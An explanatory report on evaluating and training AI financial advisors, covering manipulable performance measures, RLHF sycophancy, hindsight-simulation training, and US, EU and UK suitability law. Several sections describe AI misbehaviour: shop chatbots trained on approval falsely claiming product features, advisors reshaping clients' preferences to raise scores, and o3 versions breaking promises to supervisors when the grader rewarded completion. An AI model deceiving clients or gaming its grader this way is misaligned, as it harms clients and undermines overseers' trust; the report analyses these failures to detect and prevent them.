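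Hidden risk is harder to spot. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager, Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million and no investment skill. Oz sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, happens within a year. He sells 111 of them at the fair price of $100,000 each and puts all the money, about $111 million, into Treasury bills that pay 4%.

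There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case the fund has $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and investors are left with about $4.5 million. The average return is a little over 4% before fees, so investors could have done about as well by buying Treasury bills themselves. But Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees over that time.

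Foster and Young prove a general version of this result. By selling the right contracts, a manager without skill can beat a benchmark by a factor of x in a year with probability 1/x, but loses everything otherwise. The probability of beating it by 10% every year for five years is 1/1.1⁵, or about 62%. Five good years are therefore very weak evidence that a manager has skill.

The Sharpe ratio can make such strategies look even better. Goetzmann and colleagues found that a manager with no special knowledge of the market gets the highest expected ratio from a strategy that earns small, steady profits with an occasional large loss. In 1998, a fund with a similar strategy claimed to have the best Sharpe ratio in the industry. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in that fund.

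Unusually good years lower the Sharpe ratio by raising volatility. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which companies would beat the others in their industry. The analysts' portfolios returned an average of about 64% a year, but even all the portfolios combined had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26. Strategies that people propose in practice often have ratios between 1 and 3.

Consumer advisors are unlikely to sell exotic contracts, but ordinary investments can have some of the same features. Goetzmann and colleagues cite evidence that small companies' shares behave partly like an insurance policy does for its seller. Dollar-weighted return is even easier to manipulate. An advisor judged by that measure could raise it by telling clients to cash out if their first year is good, like the player in Hayley's coin game who quits after a win.

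Ingersoll et al. (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, show that gaming can substantially raise popular performance scores even when trading is expensive. They also describe a measure that, under certain conditions, a manager without information can't raise by trading. It resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's past returns, which is close to the certainty equivalent in the example above. With a γ of 2, Oz's gamble is as bad for an investor as a certain loss of about two-thirds of the money, so strategies like it should score terribly over time. But a score based on past returns can't include a crash that hasn't happened yet, so Oz's fund would still look excellent in most five-year records.

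Paying advisors later doesn't solve this. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks leave room for gaming unless investors can see the manager's positions and strategy. A platform that holds its clients' accounts can see the positions, so it is much better able to catch hidden risk than a website that ranks advisors by their returns.

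### Fairer comparisons

A platform can avoid crediting an advisor for having easy clients by keeping a randomised *holdout*, a group of eligible customers who aren't offered the advisor. It then has to compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who never used the advisor or soon left. If it counted only the clients who stayed, an advisor could improve its score by driving away the nervous ones. Counting everyone makes the effect harder to detect. If only a quarter of the people offered the advisor use it, the average effect falls by three-quarters, and the trial needs 16 times as many clients as it would if everyone used it. Detecting a 1.2-point effect among users would then take about 17,400 clients per group.

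Pairing similar clients reduces the number needed. Real clients can't go through the same market twice, as the simulated Chinese investors did, but a platform can find two with nearly identical portfolios, assign one of them at random to the advisor, and compare their returns over the same months. If the returns within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the number of clients needed per group falls by 80%, so 1,090 becomes about 220 and 156,800 becomes about 31,400.

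Researchers can also compare each account with what it would have earned if the client had left the starting portfolio alone. This removes most of the effect of market swings, because a crash affects both figures. If the difference had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, a trial could detect even a 0.10-point effect with about 6,300 clients per group. However, the comparison covers only the client's trades. If an advisor put a nervous client into 90% shares and the client then sold, the sale would count against the advisor but the choice of portfolio would not.

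These methods can't show whether the portfolio was right. If two advisors recommend 60% and 90% in shares, removing the effect of market luck also removes most of the difference between their clients' results. The choice between the two portfolios has to rest on expected returns, the client's finances and how much loss the client can stand, all assessed before the results are known.

### Measures closer to the advice

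Researchers can instead measure something that advice changes quickly and that should affect welfare later. Fees are the best example. In the 2020 version of the Vanguard study, the average charge on clients' funds fell by 0.10 points. A researcher can see that change in the accounts in the month it happens, but detecting the same 0.10 points in one year's returns would take those 156,800 clients per group.

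Fees are a fair substitute for realised welfare because their effect on wealth is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on what the client does next. The total must include the advisor's own charge, which exceeded the fee savings for most Vanguard clients. Diversification is nearly as good a measure because spreading money over many companies reduces risk without lowering the expected return. The change is visible in the account at once, though the client can undo it later.

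Savings rates have turned out to be a misleading measure, though they look just as simple. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied American companies that began enrolling employees in retirement plans automatically, raising their contributions automatically each year, or both. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reports that they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the changes at nine firms with 55,937 hired in the year before. The gains were smaller than early savings rates suggested because people changed jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, withdrew much of the money when they left, or opted out of the yearly increases.

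The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that at firms that introduced automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases together, the gain in savings was 3.5% of income at first, but 0.8% after accounting for what employees actually did. At firms that added the yearly increases later, the gain fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. A summary by Laibson and Beshears (2024) puts the long-run effect of automatic enrolment at 0.6% of income and that of automatic increases at 0.2%. Only 39% of employees with automatic increases took the first one. An AI advisor judged by its clients' savings rate after six months could therefore look four to six times as effective as it was.

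Other substitutes fail even in the short run. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) tested two versions of a financial education course. Both worked equally well by the usual measures (financial literacy scores and whether people's choices moved in the expected direction), but only the version with practice and feedback made people's mistakes less costly on average. Choices can move in the right direction on average even if some people overshoot or move away from choices that were already good. A trial that reports only that an advisor's clients held more shares has the same weakness.

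Panic sales are an intermediate case. Suppose an advisor halves the share of clients who make at least one panic sale in thirteen years, from 9% to 4.5%, and each sale would have cost 22% of the client's wealth, as in the opening example. The average client gains about 1% in total, or less than 0.08 points a year. A trial would need about 20,800 clients per group to detect that gain in thirteen years of returns, with the same 10-point variation and no shared market luck, but only about 480 per group to detect the fall in panic sales. The average also doesn't show that most clients gain nothing while a few avoid losing more than a fifth of their savings.

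The cost of a sale, however, depends heavily on when the client sells and buys back. An advisor could also prevent panic sales by making it hard to sell, or by keeping clients in cash so that they had nothing to sell. A better measure would be the number of months clients spend out of the market, counted from the day they are first advised. It would penalise an advisor who kept clients in cash and give credit to one who failed to stop a sale but got the client to buy back within weeks.

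Any such measure needs checking against long-run results by comparing advisors rather than clients. Clients who never panic probably end up richer, but they may also earn and save more, so an advisor who stops other clients from selling won't necessarily make those clients as rich. A platform could test the measure by running many randomised trials, each with a different version of its advisor, and following the accounts for years. If the versions that most reduced time out of the market also left clients with more money at the same level of risk, the measure would be a fair substitute for long-run results when judging the advisors it was tested on. The follow-up should probably continue after clients change jobs and move their accounts, because Choi, Laibson and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain in retirement saving disappeared at that point.

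## Training an AI advisor on client outcomes

A measure that is good enough for grading an AI advisor can still be a bad reward for training one. To train a language model on a reward, a company has the model write many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever raises the score, even if the advice is no better. For example, if clients spend few months out of the market and the company never trained the advisor on that number, the advisor probably helped nervous clients stay invested. If the company did train on it, the advisor may be discouraging clients from selling by exaggerating the tax they would owe.

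### Approval right after the reply

Chatbot training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give similar replies. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works well when people can judge success at once, as with code that either runs or doesn't. It works less well for advice, because what people want to hear often differs from what would serve them best.

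Suppose a frightened client asks an AI advisor whether to sell everything in a crash. The advisor could agree that selling would protect what is left, or it could explain why the client should probably hold and admit that prices could fall further. Many frightened people would prefer the first reply, and nobody revises the rating when prices recover. Experiments have shown that satisfaction can fail to reflect large differences in the quality of people's decisions, and RLHF trains models to score well on a similar judgement. Anderson and colleagues add that companies that charge by use, or want users to keep coming back, have a commercial reason to reward pleasant conversations.

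Developers can also train against flattery directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a sample of a million conversations sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic (2026) says it used the findings to improve the training of two later models. This seems useful, but a classifier that reads only the conversation can't tell whether the client was better off afterwards, so it could pass a chatbot that stood firmly by a bad recommendation.

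### Feedback after simulated consequences

The main proposal for using outcomes in training is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out. The chatbot's words influence that guess, so it can earn a better rating by making the person too optimistic. *RLHS* instead shows the rater a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't change the facts by misdescribing them.

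The researchers tested the idea mainly in a simulated shop. Each customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The chatbot has access to the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, decides what to buy, and rates which of two shops' chatbots gave better service. In ordinary training it makes this judgment right after the conversations, while in hindsight training it is first told whether the product it bought meets the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller models as shop assistants.

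Each purchase receives a "true utility" score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer who needs an 8K television buys one for $1,860 when the cheapest costs $1,438, the score is 0.77.

With immediate feedback, one of the models, Llama-2-7B, averaged a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. It often claimed that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Tests with restaurant recommendations and online courses showed the same pattern.

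Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each make one shopping decision with a version of Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The study is good evidence that judging chatbots by immediate approval can reward false claims, although it took about five minutes and the researchers assigned participants their requirements.

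Hindsight training also failed in a case where a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer would learn that the racks were adjustable but never find out about the $180 saving. Similarly, a financial advisor could recommend an expensive index fund, and the client would see it rise with the market and have no reason to complain. To prevent this, the rater has to see the alternatives as well as the client's own result. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater sees everything, but a company would have to deliberately build the comparison with alternatives into its feedback.

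### Outcomes that take decades

The simulator can look up a television's resolution, but to simulate the result of pension advice, it would have to invent decades of market returns, pay rises, job losses and client decisions.

Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far off the feedback can be if the rater sees only the first N periods after the advice. The estimated difference in benefit between two advisors is wrong by at most

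βᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − β),

where β is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in any one period. As a share of the largest possible difference, this is simply βᴺ⁺¹. With a yearly β of 0.96, ten years of hindsight could still leave out 64% of that difference, and thirty years could leave out 28%. Getting below 10% takes 56 years. This is a worst case, since a client's wealth after ten years already reveals a good deal about the next twenty, but it shows why a follow-up after a few months would be no substitute.

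Simulation solves the problem of market luck. A company can average each recommendation's results over thousands of simulated futures, or compare two recommendations in the same futures. But the training reward then depends on the simulator's assumptions. In the simplest version of portfolio theory, the best proportion to hold in shares is their expected extra return divided by γσ², where γ is the client's dislike of risk and σ is volatility. With an extra return of 6.4 points, a volatility of 20% and a γ of 5.3, the best proportion is 30%. If the true extra return is half as large, the best proportion is 15%, and an advisor trained on the first assumption would recommend twice as much in shares as it should.

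Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do little harm because the chatbot can't influence them. In their shopping experiment, replacing the large simulator with the small model itself lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But an error can skew training even if the chatbot can't influence it. If the simulated market never has a long slump, training will favour advice that does badly in one. The simulator also has to predict whether a client who received a clear warning would stay invested in a crash, and nobody has good data on that.

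Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to reward progress along the way. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict clients' eventual outcomes, and using a method called potential-based shaping to turn its forecasts into frequent rewards. Suppose a client follows advice to switch to cheaper funds, and the forecast of their retirement income rises from $40,000 to $42,000 a year. The advisor immediately earns 2,000 points. If the client switches back a year later, the advisor loses those points, so it gets no lasting credit for a temporary change.

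At retirement, the final reward is the actual income minus the latest forecast. Without discounting, all the rewards then add up to the actual income minus the first forecast, so the errors in the later forecasts cancel out. No advice could have changed the first forecast. But a company would replace its model many times before a 30-year-old client retired, and if training stops before the actual income is known, the errors in the latest forecast stay in the reward.

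### Changing the client instead of the advice

The shopping customers had fixed requirements, so a chatbot couldn't raise its score by talking them into wanting something else. Financial clients' preferences are easier to change. In the earlier example of two advisors, a client with a γ of 2 valued the risky portfolio at $121,200 and the safer one at $134,300. If an advisor persuades this client to describe themselves as bolder, with a γ of 1, the risky portfolio scores $141,400. The advisor's score rises by about $7,000, but switching to the risky portfolio costs the client $13,100 by their original preferences.

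Judging the advisor by whether clients reach their goals has the same weakness. The risky portfolio had a 50% chance of reaching the client's target of $120,000. If the advisor talks the client down to a target of $80,000, the chance rises to 100%. The advisor can learn to do this without intending to, if such conversations tend to score better in training.

The best defence is probably to record the client's preferences before the advisor says anything and score the advice against that record. The score should also depend on the client's capacity for loss, because a company can check much of that in account records, which a persuasive conversation doesn't change.

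Freezing preferences entirely would go too far, however. A client who thinks a diversified fund could easily fall to zero may reasonably become more willing to take risks once the advisor corrects the mistake. One compromise is to require advice to score well under both the old and the new preferences until the client confirms the change some weeks later. The risky portfolio would fail that test because it is worse than the safer one when γ is 2.

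### Keeping real outcomes for evaluation

*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Intuit trained a model to give financial advice, though to businesses rather than households. Intuit trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to recommend ways of raising a company's gross profit. For each company, the model writes 12 recommendations. A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, checks each one against ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it cites a real number from the accounts and acknowledges the main risk. The quality score is the share of criteria met, and the reward is that score minus a small penalty for overlong reasoning. If the judge decides that the advice would seriously harm the business, the quality score is zero regardless of the other criteria. Training then favours the recommendations that scored above the average of their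 group of 12.

Ben Shoham and colleagues use actual profits only in a separate audit, not in the reward. For the audit, they match each recommendation to one of 60 standard actions, then estimate from past records how much that action raised gross-profit growth at similar businesses.

| Model | Judge's score (out of 10) | Estimated effect on yearly gross-profit growth (points) | Recommendations with a negative estimated effect |
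|---|---|---|---|
| Intuit's trained model | 9.51 | 2.3 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 1.0 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.3 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.46 | 1.7 | 19% |

The trained model came first with the judge and in the audit, so learning to satisfy the judge doesn't seem to have made its advice worse. But the untrained model came last of the six with the judge and second in the audit, so a company that relied on the judge alone would have underrated it. Claude Opus 4.5, which did the judging, gave the advice with the worst estimated effect.

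Businesses that took an action may have differed from the others in ways the audit's records don't show. The audit also leaves out advice that doesn't match a standard action, and no business followed the model's recommendations and reported the results. Still, because outcomes were kept out of training, the model had no chance to learn to exploit these flaws. That protection weakens if a company keeps producing new versions and releasing whichever does best in the audit, because repeated selection is a slow form of training.

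OpenAI has published less about its personal finance feature. The announcement gives benchmark scores but no client outcomes or description of how OpenAI rewarded the model for financial advice during training.

### Models that aim at the grader

An outcome reward could also train a model to prioritize the measurement over the client. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

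An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

These were not released models, and nobody appears to have run the test on a financial advisor. But if an AI advisor learned that the company checks clients' accounts after twelve months, similar behaviour would mean giving advice that looks good in month twelve, such as recommending that clients sell insurance against rare disasters, as the imaginary fund manager Oz did.

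A company could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to check before release whether its advisor bases its advice on what the grader rewards. It would teach one copy of the advisor that the grader rewards account growth and another that the grader rewards meeting the client's own goals, then have both advise the same clients. If the two copies' advice differs a good deal, the advisor is following the grader.

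A model can learn to maximise a badly chosen reward. *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that neither maximising a reward nor doing well on past prices shows that a trading agent is following its client's instructions. It treats choosing the wrong reward and failing to learn from the reward as separate errors that need separate checks.

### The firm's own revenue

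The firm that trains the advisor chooses what to reward, and it may include its own income in the reward. Suppose the reward is (1 − w) times the client's gain plus w times the firm's gain, and the firm sells a fund that costs the client $100 more than an equivalent one and earns the firm an extra $100. Recommending the more expensive fund changes the reward by −100(1 − w) + 100w, which is positive only if w is above one half, so a weight of 20% would not be enough to make the advisor recommend it.

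That result depends on the reward counting the client's whole loss. If the feedback comes from clients who never hear about the cheaper fund, like the dishwasher customer, the first term disappears, and any positive weight on revenue is enough to overturn the result. Revenue can also enter the reward indirectly, through measures such as time spent in the app or number of trades. Feng and colleagues describe how Robinhood used notifications to draw customers' attention to volatile shares. In early 2021, about 81% of its revenue came from trading firms that paid to handle its customers' orders. An AI trained to increase that revenue would probably learn to encourage trading, even if nobody asked it to.

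Feng and colleagues propose treating loyalty to the client as a design requirement. Companies would exclude engagement measures from the advisor's objective, let the advisor recommend only suitable, cost-effective products, and audit whether its recommendations favour the provider. They would also log the reasons for each recommendation and monitor what happens to clients. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers disclose what each chatbot mode is optimised for, so that outsiders can compare its behaviour with the stated aim.

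Some of these requirements work better as hard limits than as parts of a score. A rule against recommending a fund when a cheaper one tracks the same index would stop the advisor from offsetting a higher fee with a better result elsewhere. But someone has to foresee the problem to write such a rule, and Intuit's harm check, which looks for significant harm, probably wouldn't flag a fee that is merely too high.

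Referrals would be an early test of training an AI advisor on client outcomes. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether it or Intuit would earn a commission when users apply for a credit card inside ChatGPT. If either does, completed applications should not count toward the training reward.

### When the client wants to sell anyway

If a company rewards an AI advisor for preventing panicked sales, training may teach it to resist every sale in a falling market. Some clients who want to sell will have lost their jobs and need the money. Others will understand the likely cost of selling and still prefer it to worrying about further losses.

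Anderson and colleagues, who write about general life advice, would let users choose the advisor's role. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them when it matters. The coach must briefly justify each challenge using the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or change modes. Anderson and colleagues accept that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels still steer people.

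A client could agree to a cooling-off prompt to guard against panic selling. In a calm year, they might write a message to themselves and ask to see it, then wait a day, whenever they try to sell more than a fifth of their shares after a crash. A sample savings plan in OpenAI's announcement similarly delays any purchase over $75 by 24 hours. Waiting is riskier with shares because the price may fall further overnight, so the client should be able to skip the wait. Many frightened clients will skip it, and the prompt will not help them much.

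The training reward also has to take the client's answer into account. If every confirmed sale counts as a failure, training will favour prompts that frighten or wear down the client. A better rule would leave a sale out of the reward once the client has seen an accurate account of the costs and alternatives and confirmed the order. The advisor would get no credit for stopping some sales that clients would have regretted, but it would also gain nothing by pressuring people who have made up their minds.

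An advisor can also protect clients by being slow to change its recommendations. Feng and colleagues warn that a system that learns from clients' behaviour might cut their shareholdings after a temporary loss and lock in the loss. They suggest "circuit breakers" that slow these changes in turbulent markets. A client could still sell in a crash, but the advisor would wait before treating the sale as a lasting change in how much risk they want.

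## What fiduciary duty and suitability rules require of advice

An advisor can meet the main legal standards in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom even if the client ends up poorer. Regulators and courts mostly judge advice on what could be known when it was given, though British rules also require firms to check how their clients are doing. These standards apply to regulated firms, and which AI products they cover is a separate question.

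### American advisers and brokers

American law distinguishes investment advisers, who charge for advice, from brokers, who earn money mainly when customers trade. An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act doesn't define this duty, so the main official guide is the *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

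The SEC divides fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. To meet the duty of care, an adviser must ask about the client's finances, experience and goals, investigate the investment, and form a "reasonable belief" that the advice is in the client's best interest. The adviser must consider whether clients "can and are willing to tolerate the risks of those investments". The adviser must also consider cost, but doesn't have to recommend the cheapest product.

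The reasonable-belief standard is a test of conduct, because a reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong. The SEC can act against an adviser for negligence without proving intent to deceive, but a bad result without carelessness is not negligence.

The duty of loyalty forbids advisers from putting their own interests ahead of the client's. They must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Disclosure doesn't excuse advice that is against the client's interest. Because the duty applies to conduct, an adviser who secretly takes a payment for recommending a fund breaches it even if the fund performs very well.

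Brokers have had to follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, since June 2020. The current text, in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made" and to use "reasonable diligence, care, and skill". When the SEC adopted the rule, it said it would assess compliance on the facts at the time of the recommendation "(and not in hindsight)". The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, repeats the phrase.

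The older suitability rule comes from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Rule 2111 requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. According to FINRA's guidance, the rule's focus is "whether the recommendation was suitable when it was made". FINRA's *2111. Suitability* excludes recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, so it no longer applies to most advice brokers give households.

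The American rules partly support the view that a recommendation must account for the client's temperament. FINRA defines risk tolerance as both the ability and the willingness to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. If a client told an advisor that they sold everything in the 2020 crash, and the advisor then put all of that client's savings into shares, the advisor would struggle to show a reasonable belief that the client could tolerate the risk, whatever the market did next.

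An advisor can usually rely on what the client says, but under FINRA's guidance, brokers should look further if their own questions were confusing, if the client shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or if other "red flags" suggest that the information is wrong. This standard is generous to brokers, since people's answers about risk often change within a couple of years. An advisor who asks a single question about risk may be acting lawfully on an answer that is a poor guide to what the client will do.

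### Trusts and pensions

The rule against hindsight is even plainer in American trust law. Most states have adopted some version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law for trustees, who manage money for someone else's benefit. Under the Kansas version, set out in *Reviewing compliance* (Kansas Legislature, 2019), a trustee's compliance is judged by the circumstances at the time of the decision "and not by hindsight".

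The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* goes further, adding that the test is "by the trustee's conduct and not by the return realized" and that trailing a financial index is not evidence of a breach. DALBAR's comparison of the average investor with the S&P 500 would therefore not be evidence of a breach by a New Hampshire trustee.

The Act's standard of care covers monitoring investments as well as making them, according to the law firm Stimmel Law. The rule against hindsight therefore doesn't excuse a trustee who fails to review a portfolio. A court can judge that failure by what a careful trustee would have noticed at the time.

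American pension law works much the same way. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires the people who run workplace plans to act with the care of a prudent person "under the circumstances then prevailing". In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), employees complained that their plan offered expensive versions of funds when nearly identical cheaper ones were available. The lower courts had ruled it too late to challenge funds added more than six years before the lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their reasoning, because a trustee has a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones.

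Trust law offers less guidance on panic selling, since the beneficiary of a trust usually can't sell the trust's shares. In many workplace pension plans, however, employees choose their own funds. If the plan meets certain conditions, ERISA protects the people who run it from liability for losses that result from those choices. They can still be liable for offering bad funds.

### The European Union

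The main EU law on investment advice is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since 2018. Before recommending an investment, a firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. It may recommend only what suits the client and, in particular, is "in accordance with his risk tolerance and ability to bear losses".

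Under the detailed rules, a recommended investment must meet the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance. The client must also be able to afford the possible losses and have enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the firm can't get the information it needs, it may not make a recommendation. If it advises a client to switch investments, it must show that the benefits are greater than the costs.

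These questions separate the client's willingness to take risk from their capacity for loss, a distinction that GPT-4o largely missed. The answers don't depend on how the investment later performs, so a firm that ignored this distinction could fail the test even if every client made money.

The EU has been trying to revise these rules since May 2023, when the European Commission proposed its Retail Investment Strategy. According to the Council of the EU, the package consists of a regulation on information documents for packaged investment products and a directive amending MiFID II and several other laws. The Commission's original proposal would have required advisors to consider whether a client's portfolio was diversified and to recommend the most cost-efficient of the suitable products. These would have been useful checks on the advice, though not on how clients fared.

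Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025. *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors* (Roux, 2026) reports that the ambassadors accepted the final text on June 5. The Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286 on November 12, although its approval was supposed to be a formality, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*.

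René Repasi, who leads Germany's Social Democrats in the Parliament, argued that the directive would have overloaded consumers with information about costs and products, and criticised it for not banning commissions. Markus Ferber, a conservative, objected to adding more regulation.

The Parliament approved the other part of the strategy on the same day. In *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), Renew Europe welcomes that part's new "Product at a glance" section, which will summarise each investment in simpler terms. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, the Parliament's lead negotiator and a member of Renew Europe, expects the rejected rules on financial influencers to be delayed indefinitely.

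The directive may still become law, because the Council still had to vote on it after the Parliament rejected it, and the two sides could negotiate amendments. But even before the Parliament's vote, the law firm Linklaters expected most of the new rules to apply only from around the second quarter of 2029, so advisors will be working under the existing suitability test for some years.

### The United Kingdom

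British firms that give personal investment advice must meet a suitability test that the UK inherited from MiFID II. Since July 2023, they have also had to follow the Consumer Duty, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its central principle is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support.

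This is mainly a test of conduct, because the principle requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes, not to guarantee them. The FCA compares the firm's conduct with what a prudent firm would do in the same business with a proper understanding of its customers. Harm counts as foreseeable only if the firm knew about it or could reasonably have known at the time.

The FCA accepts in its guidance that firms can't prevent every loss. A firm doesn't have to protect customers from risks that it reasonably believes they understood and accepted, and customers remain responsible for their own decisions. An advisor wouldn't breach the Duty just because the stock market fell by 30%, but might if it had led clients to think that such a fall was impossible.

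The Duty differs most from the American and EU rules in requiring firms to monitor results. A firm must regularly check what outcomes customers get from its products, communications and support, and whether some groups do worse than others. It must act on any problems it finds, and its board must review the findings at least once a year. The FCA doesn't prescribe one measure of a good outcome, so firms must choose among measures such as fees, complaints, investment returns and how long customers stay invested.

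Clients can't sue a firm for damages over a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and can order compensation.

### The case for judging conduct

Results depend heavily on luck, which is the strongest reason to judge advisors by their conduct. A rule based on results would punish careful advisors after a crash and excuse reckless ones after a boom. An explicit rule against hindsight also requires judges and arbitrators to resist outcome bias.

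Judging conduct also seems fairer to advisors, because they don't control the market and usually don't control the client. An advisor who explained the risks clearly and recommended a sensible portfolio can't do much to stop a client from selling on their own through an app. Results still matter to compensation, since a client who lost nothing usually has little to claim, but a loss doesn't establish that the advisor was at fault.

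Liability for losses would also make advisors too cautious. Suppose an advisor charges 1% a year, or $100 on a $10,000 portfolio, and has to refund any loss the portfolio makes during the year. If returns follow a normal distribution with an average of 6% and a volatility of 12%, there is a 31% chance of a loss. The average refund, including years with no refund, is about $237. The advisor would lose money on average, and would have an obvious reason to recommend cash instead.

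Holding cash would rarely cause a loss that a client would complain about, but it could leave the client much poorer by retirement than investing would. Few clients would notice that shortfall, and it would be hard to prove.

### The case for monitoring outcomes

Even a careful review of one client's file can miss a fault that affects thousands of clients. Suppose a firm's questionnaire asks whether clients are comfortable with large losses, and 10,000 of them tick "yes". At the October 2008 rate in the American brokerage study, about 31 of them would make a panic sale in the worst month of a crash. If 150 of them sell everything in a similar month, the questionnaire is probably not measuring their tolerance for losses.

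No single file would show this, because each would contain a completed questionnaire, a recommendation that matched the answers, and a record that the client later changed their mind. The firm can also reduce the effect of market luck by comparing these clients with others who answered a different questionnaire and lived through the same crash.

Monitoring outcomes in this way doesn't conflict with the rule against hindsight, because the ex ante standard judges advice by what the firm knew when it gave it. The firm may have had good reason to trust its questionnaire before the crash, but once it has seen the results, it can no longer reasonably rely on the same questionnaire for new clients.

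If a rule covers only a firm's conduct and doesn't require it to look at results, the firm can benefit from not checking how its clients fare. It can go on believing that its advice works, and it won't create records that a client's lawyer could use against it. The Consumer Duty discourages this by treating the failure to check as a breach.

Firms may improve the figures instead of the service, so regulators would need to look at which clients a firm accepts and how it treats those who want to leave. Monitoring also costs money, and a small firm with 80 clients won't learn much from three panic sales. The argument for judging advice by client outcomes is much stronger for large automated services, which give similar advice to many people and already hold the data.

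### One panicked client under three sets of rules

Suppose a 40-year-old with a secure job and emergency savings has $10,000 to invest and won't need it until retirement. The client says they could accept a temporary fall of a third, and the advisor recommends a diversified share fund. As in the opening example, the client invests the $10,000, sells for $7,000 in a crash and ends up $2,220 short.

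The recommendation was probably suitable under all three sets of rules, and the missing $2,220 is not evidence against that. Whether the advisor should have done more afterward depends mainly on what service the client was paying for.

| Service | Duty to monitor the client's account | Duty to contact the client during the crash |
|---|---|---|
| US adviser with a continuing fee based on assets | Yes, and fairly extensive unless the client agreed to less | Depends on the agreement and the client's needs |
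| US adviser paid once for a plan | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| US broker with no monitoring agreement | No | No |
| US broker who agreed to quarterly reviews | On the agreed dates | Not before the next review |
| EU advisor giving one-off advice | No | No |
| EU advisor offering periodic suitability assessments | At least once a year | No automatic duty before the next assessment |
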